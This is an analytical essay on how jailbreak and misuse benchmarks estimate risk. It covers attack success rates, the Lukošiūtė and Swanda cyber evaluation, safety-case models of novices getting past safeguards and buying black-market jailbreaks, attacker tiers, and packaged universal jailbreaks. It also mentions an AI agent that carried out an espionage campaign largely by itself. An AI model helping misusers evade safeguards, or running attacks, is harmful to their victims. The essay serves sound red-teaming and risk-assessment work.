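An attack success rate usually gives every request the same weight, regardless of how many people would want the answer. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) describes a similar problem in an older field, based on a review of published examples of supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning. In some, academics had beaten a realistic system, but it wasn't clear who would want to do so in real life.

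The rate also depends on how many tries the benchmark gives the attacker. Suppose each try at a jailbreak has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others. The same model's rate would be about 3% if the benchmark allows three tries per request, and about 87% if it allows 200. A curious beginner might well stop after three tries, but a professional could use software to make 200.

### Willing models and correct answers

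A model's answer to a harmful request can be useless to the person who asked. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, tested this for hacking. They wrote 100 requests for help with small technical tasks from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, choosing tasks where software could check the answers. Each request had two versions, one stating a malicious purpose and one worded like a programmer's ordinary question. They tried these requests, along with 40 of HarmBench's hacking requests, on three of the best models available in late 2024.

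| Model | Answered HarmBench's hacking requests | Answered requests with a stated malicious purpose | Answered ordinary-sounding requests | Answered these correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 64% | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 13% | 68% | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34% | 81% | 90% | 33% |

Gemini looks by far the most useful model to a hacker on HarmBench's requests, but it was the least useful when judged by correct answers to realistic questions. HarmBench's requests were so openly criminal that the models mostly refused them, so the results are weak evidence of how much help a hacker could get by asking for something more specific.

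The test was small, and its software graded many answers by looking for expected phrases, so it could have marked some correct ones wrong. The models are two years old, and today's would surely get more of the questions right. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expected accuracy to rise. But researchers still need to measure accuracy and willingness separately with newer models.

More broadly, they argue that researchers should study why misusers adopt a tool. They expect people to adopt one that cuts costs, lets them attack many more victims, takes little skill or helps them avoid detection. Phishing emails from a chatbot seem to meet all of these conditions, yet the FBI recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT came out. Another count of phishing attacks fell suddenly that March, apparently because a company that gave away web addresses had shut down. This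 suggests that the need to write emails had not been limiting the fraudsters. Cormac Herley has also argued that some scammers write implausible messages deliberately, so that only the most gullible people reply. A benchmark that rewards convincing emails might therefore measure something these scammers don't want.

The phishing figures end in 2024, before much of the AI-enabled fraud described earlier, so they are better evidence of slow adoption than of no adoption. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also discuss the objection that nobody can reliably predict which abilities criminals will take up, so broad tests could provide an early warning even if many of the tested abilities never matter. They reply that researchers have limited time and must somehow choose what to test. Limited time is a good reason to study adoption, but it doesn't make predictions of adoption accurate.

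### A precedent from machine-learning security

Researchers have misjudged attackers this way before. From 2013 on, thousands of papers studied adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a model misclassify them. Attackers can find these changes efficiently if they know the model's gradients, which measure how the output shifts when each part of the input changes slightly.

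Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for criminals who did this. They found none in a public database of AI incidents, so they asked a security company for data from its phishing website detector. In July 2022, the detector was unsure about some 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small number of the others and found decades-old tricks.

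A review of 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 found 88 that concerned attacks on machine learning. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the cost of human labour. Papers about attacks usually measured effort by how many times the attacker had to query the model.

A 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector shows why the number of queries is a poor measure of an attacker's labour. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. The contest rewarded using few queries, but a criminal who wanted to start quickly might have preferred the third-place team's approach.

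Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find criminals who compute gradients doesn't prove there are none. Successful attackers rarely explain themselves, and *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) notes that only the person who made a phishing page could confirm how it was meant to fool the detector. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites the lack of evidence when discussing software that detects network intrusions, but it relies on earlier work by some of the same researchers.

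The comparison with jailbreaks is only partial, because misusers do use and sell jailbreaks. But they too choose the easiest method that works. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. They also warn against testing a model in isolation. Facebook's spam filter, for example, has several layers, and a spammer has to get through all of them. A jailbreak benchmark that ignores bans and monitoring can similarly make a hosted model look easier to misuse than it is.

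### Asking whether anyone would bother

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) offers a way to judge how likely a given misuse is. The name stands for plausibility, performance and observed use. Researchers first ask whether a system can do the harmful thing at all, usually by having experts try to make it happen once. They then ask how well, how reliably and how cheaply it does so compared with other tools. Finally, they look for people who use it that way and record who they are, what they do with it and how often.

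A high attack success rate mostly answers the first question. In a much-discussed 2023 exercise, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got a chatbot to name four viruses or bacteria that might cause a pandemic and explain how to make them. This exercise also addressed only the first question, because it didn't test whether the students would have done as well with a search engine. Later studies that made such comparisons gave less clear results about the danger.

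Observation can also correct a mistaken threat model. In the 1980s, American officials feared that if encryption software became public, the Soviet Union would use it to break into American networks. The threat that emerged came from criminals, who encrypted their files and messages to hide their activities.

Evidence of real misuse comes too late to help with an unreleased model, and it leaves out people who hide their misuse well. When experts fail to make a model do something, they may have overlooked an approach that works. No single stage is therefore enough, but a benchmark could take its types of misuser from observed use and its comparisons from the performance stage.

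### From testers' hours to estimated risk

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe how a hypothetical developer could argue this for a model that would be dangerous without safeguards. They concentrate on novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

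Experts on the threat first write a representative set of harmful requests. The developer then pays a team of testers to get the model to answer as many as possible, and records how the number of answered requests grows with the hours each tester spends. When the system would have banned a tester, the developer adds time to that tester's hours instead of closing the account, because constant bans would interrupt the work. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to open new accounts.

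The next step converts hours into risk. The expected damage in a year is

*a* × *D* × *p*.

Here *a* is the number of serious attempts, *D* is the damage from each success, and *p* is the average chance of success. To find *p*, the experts estimate how long novices would be willing to try and how likely they would be to succeed after a given amount of time.

Safeguards lengthen that time. If a project needs *r* requests and a novice can use *Q* answers a day, the work takes *r*/*Q* days without safeguards and *r*/*Q* + *E* days with them, where *E* is the number of days spent getting past the safeguards. A project of 100 requests at five a day would take 20 days. If evasion adds 30 days, the novice must work for 50 days to have the same chance of success as 20 days would have given without safeguards.

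Suppose there are ten attempts a year, half by novices who would give up after 30 days and half by novices who would give up after 100. If safeguards slow them down as in the last example, 30 days of effort achieve only as much as 12 would without safeguards, and 100 days only as much as 40. The chances below are invented.

| Situation | Chance of success after 30 days | Chance of success after 100 days | Expected successes a year |
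|---|---|---|---|
| The developer doesn't release the model | 1% | 2% | 0.15 |
| Release without safeguards | 5% | 20% | 1.25 |
| Release with safeguards | 1% | 7% | 0.40 |

If each success does $100 million of damage, the model adds $110 million of damage a year without safeguards and $25 million with them. The developer would release the model only if that $25 million was below the most risk it had decided to accept.

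Clymer and colleagues expect safeguards to weaken after release, when far more people start looking for jailbreaks. They therefore have the developer keep the testers working and let them buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a novice could. In a simulation with example figures, risk took three months to exceed the limit after the release of a universal jailbreak. A developer that could repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month would have acted in time.

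This is the most complete published method for getting from a jailbreak test to a decision, but it gives attackers less choice than they really have. It assumes they make the same requests in the same order, however long evasion takes. If evading the safeguards took long enough, the formula could give a novice a lower chance of success with the model than without it, because of the time lost. A real novice would probably switch to something else, so the estimate for each novice should never fall below their chance of success with the best alternative.

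The method also suits only harms that take many requests over days or weeks, and it is of little use for assessing misuse by experts. Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and argue that such a model is usually better than none.

### Attackers with tiers and budgets

Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at or with the research organisation SaferAI, cover a much wider range of attackers. They model nine kinds of cyberattack and give each one an attacker, a target and a method. They take the attackers from a five-tier scale. An amateur in the lowest tier has several days and up to $1,000 for an operation. The second tier covers one to three people with about $10,000, and the third about ten experienced professionals with $1 million. The top two tiers are for leading government hacking units.

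They first estimate the damage without AI by multiplying four numbers: how many attackers there are, how often each one attacks, how likely an attack is to succeed, and how much harm a successful attack does. For ransomware against small companies, they start with roughly 700 partners of ransomware gangs. They judge that about 200 of these are groups of the right size and that 80 of those target small companies. Of those 80, they judge that 32 both steal and encrypt the victim's data, and that about ten of the 32 break in through flaws in public-facing software. Each group makes perhaps 200 attempts a year. Several of these steps are guesses, and the plausible range for the final number of groups is one to 40.

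To estimate the chance of success, they divide the attack into steps from the ATT&CK catalogue. They multiply the steps' chances together, much as one would for a crime script, because the attacker has to complete every step. They ask experts how each number would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a particular task in Cybench or BountyBench. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for the ransomware case, then discussed and revised them. A computer then drew thousands of combinations from the experts' ranges to show how uncertain the total was.

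Small increases in all four numbers can greatly increase the total damage. Suppose the ten groups make 200 attempts each, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $300,000 of damage, for a total of $30 million. If AI raises the number of groups to 12, the attempts per group to 220, the success rate to 7% and the damage per success to $330,000, the total roughly doubles to $61 million. A safety benchmark's attack success rate doesn't measure any of these four numbers.

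In the models, the best AI of late 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine cases. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more from it. These results deserve little weight, because human experts supplied estimates for only one case. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues asked a language model to play five experts. In the one case both groups estimated, the humans predicted a much larger rise in damage, in places more than ten times as large. In two other cases, the simulated experts predicted that AI would reduce the damage, which the researchers attribute partly to the narrow ranges of those estimates.

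Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the model, so safeguards don't affect the result. They suggest that a later version could multiply the total by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. That chance would have to differ between tiers, since a gang with $1 million can buy jailbreaks and computing power that an amateur can't.

Clymer and colleagues model safeguards in detail for one kind of attacker, while Murray and colleagues model many kinds of attacker and no safeguards. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes this sort of fragmentation between benchmarks, safety cases and partial quantitative studies as the central obstacle to progress.

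### A more realistic threat model

A benchmark could combine the two approaches by stating who its misusers are, how common each type is, how much they will spend, when they give up and what they could use instead. The table gives a rough version for fraud and hacking. The two larger budgets resemble Murray and colleagues' first and third tiers. Everything else in the table is a guess that should be replaced with better evidence.

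| | Opportunists | Semi-skilled misusers | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Effort budget | An hour and $20 | A week and $1,000 | Three months and $1 million |
| Stopping rule | Stop after a few refusals | Stop when another hour no longer seems worth it | Stop when the time or money runs out |
| Task | Persuade one of 20 simulated bank customers to pay | Run the same fraud on 1,000 simulated customers while a simulated bank freezes suspicious accounts | Break into a copy of a company's network and remove a marked file |
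| Best alternative | A rival's free chatbot, or a template | A criminal chatbot, or an open-weight model on rented machines | The best open-weight model, specialist software and hired help |

The stopping rule matters as much as the budget. A fraudster with a week to spare won't spend all of it on a jailbreak if something else will do. With *v* and *s* again standing for the savings from the model and from the best alternative, they should try for another hour only while

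*k* × (*v* − *s*) > *c*,

where *k* is the chance that the hour will produce a jailbreak and *c* is what an hour of their time is worth. Suppose the model would save $200 more than the alternative, and the chance is 10%. An hour's search is then worth $20. Someone who values an hour at $25 will switch, and someone who values it at $10 will keep looking.

Designers could get closer to this behaviour by paying testers to finish the task with any tool they like and letting them keep any money they don't spend. The benchmark would then record how many testers jailbroke the model, switched to another tool or gave up. Testers standing in for opportunists would need to have no practice at jailbreaking. Clymer and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately pay skilled testers large sums for success, which makes their estimate of risk cautious but of little use for predicting what an ordinary fraudster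 would do.

The task should cover a whole crime script because help with one step may be worthless if another step fails. Long tasks also reveal dangerous abilities that a benchmark made of separate questions would not detect. Guru and colleagues gave their maximum risk score to a group that ran an espionage campaign in 2025, although it used about as many methods as dozens of medium-risk misusers. The group stood out because it had an AI agent link the stages of the attack and carry them out largely by itself.

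### How weighting changes the ranking

The invented population from the earlier harm model shows how much the choice of attacker matters. It has 900 attempts by opportunists that would do 1 unit of harm each, 90 by semi-skilled misusers that would do 10 each, and ten by experts that would do 100 each. Suppose testers who represent these classes try two models.

| Class | Break model A | Break model B |
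|---|---|---|
| Opportunists | 5% | 20% |
| Semi-skilled misusers | 30% | 25% |
| Experts | 100% | 60% |

Model A fails in 82 of the 1,000 attempts (45 + 27 + 10), or 8%. Model B fails in about 209 (180 + 22.5 + 6), or 21%. Someone who counts attempts would conclude that A is much safer.

Weighting attempts by harm reverses the ranking. The successful attempts on A do 1,315 of the 2,800 possible units of harm (45 + 270 + 1,000), or 47%. Those on B do 1,005 (180 + 225 + 600), or 36%. The ranking depends heavily on how harmful the experts are. If an expert's attempt did less than 22.5 times as much harm as an opportunist's, A would be safer by this measure too.

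Both figures still leave out what people do after a model stops them. With the earlier model's invented switching rates, A would prevent about 1,004 units of harm and B about 929, so A is again the better model. B stops four experts whom A doesn't, but they all switch to a substitute that is 95% as harmful, so stopping them prevents only 20 units. If their substitute were half as harmful, stopping them would prevent 200 units, and B would be the better model.

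In this example, a benchmark could correctly rate either model as safer. B would rate as safer if the benchmark counted only the experts' results, or if it weighted results by harm. But for abilities that experts can easily get elsewhere, a company would do more good by choosing A's safeguards over B's.

### Why experts should still attack the model

A safety benchmark should test against experts as well as typical misusers, because people share what experts discover. Services such as Kriminal package jailbreaks for people who could not have found them on their own. Clymer and colleagues consider this risk even though their safety case is about novices, because a shared jailbreak that works on almost any request could give novices the model's full abilities.

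Suppose an expert packages a jailbreak for model A that always works and reaches every semi-skilled misuser and half of the opportunists. The share of attempts that succeed would rise from 8% to 57%. A similar jailbreak for model B would raise its share from 21% to 64%. With both jailbreaks in use, A's lead over B would shrink from 13 percentage points to 7, and most of what the testers had learned about A's opportunists would be out of date.

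This matters more the longer the package works. If attempts are spread evenly over a month and the provider blocks the jailbreak after three days, about 13% of that month's attempts on A succeed. If blocking it takes 20 days, 41% do. A provider that repairs its safeguards quickly can therefore justify relying more on results from typical misusers. Nobody can repair an open-weight model after its release, so an expert's success against one is closer to a permanent success for everybody who hears of it.

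Weights also go out of date without any jailbreak. Part of the rise in risky accounts that Guru and colleagues reported may not have been real, but a benchmark with fixed weights would have missed any real increase. Tests by experts avoid this problem because they don't depend on how many misusers are experts.

Expert tests are also useful in practice because they find faults before release, when a developer can still fix them, whereas most evidence about ordinary misusers comes afterwards. And a developer that knew its benchmark simulated only impatient beginners could score well by blocking only the most obvious requests.

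### Reporting both

A benchmark doesn't have to combine these results in a single score. For the two invented models, it could publish the following.

| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeed | 8% | 21% |
| Harm done by successful attempts, as a share of the possible total | 47% | 36% |
| Harm prevented after allowing for switching | 36% | 33% |
| Experts who succeed | 100% | 60% |
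| Attempts that succeed while a packaged jailbreak circulates | 57% | 64% |

A safety benchmark should also report the hours and money that testers in each class spent, the quality of the help they got, and how long the provider took to block a jailbreak after testers began sharing it. Readers who disagree with the weights could then substitute their own. Ranges would be better than single figures because the number of experts and the harm they do are so uncertain.

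The most relevant row depends on the reader. A bank that wants to reduce ordinary fraud should care most about how much harm is still prevented after attackers switch to alternatives. A government worried about biological weapons should look first at expert attackers, and at how much the model adds to what they could do without it. A good result with opportunists should not offset a bad result with experts.
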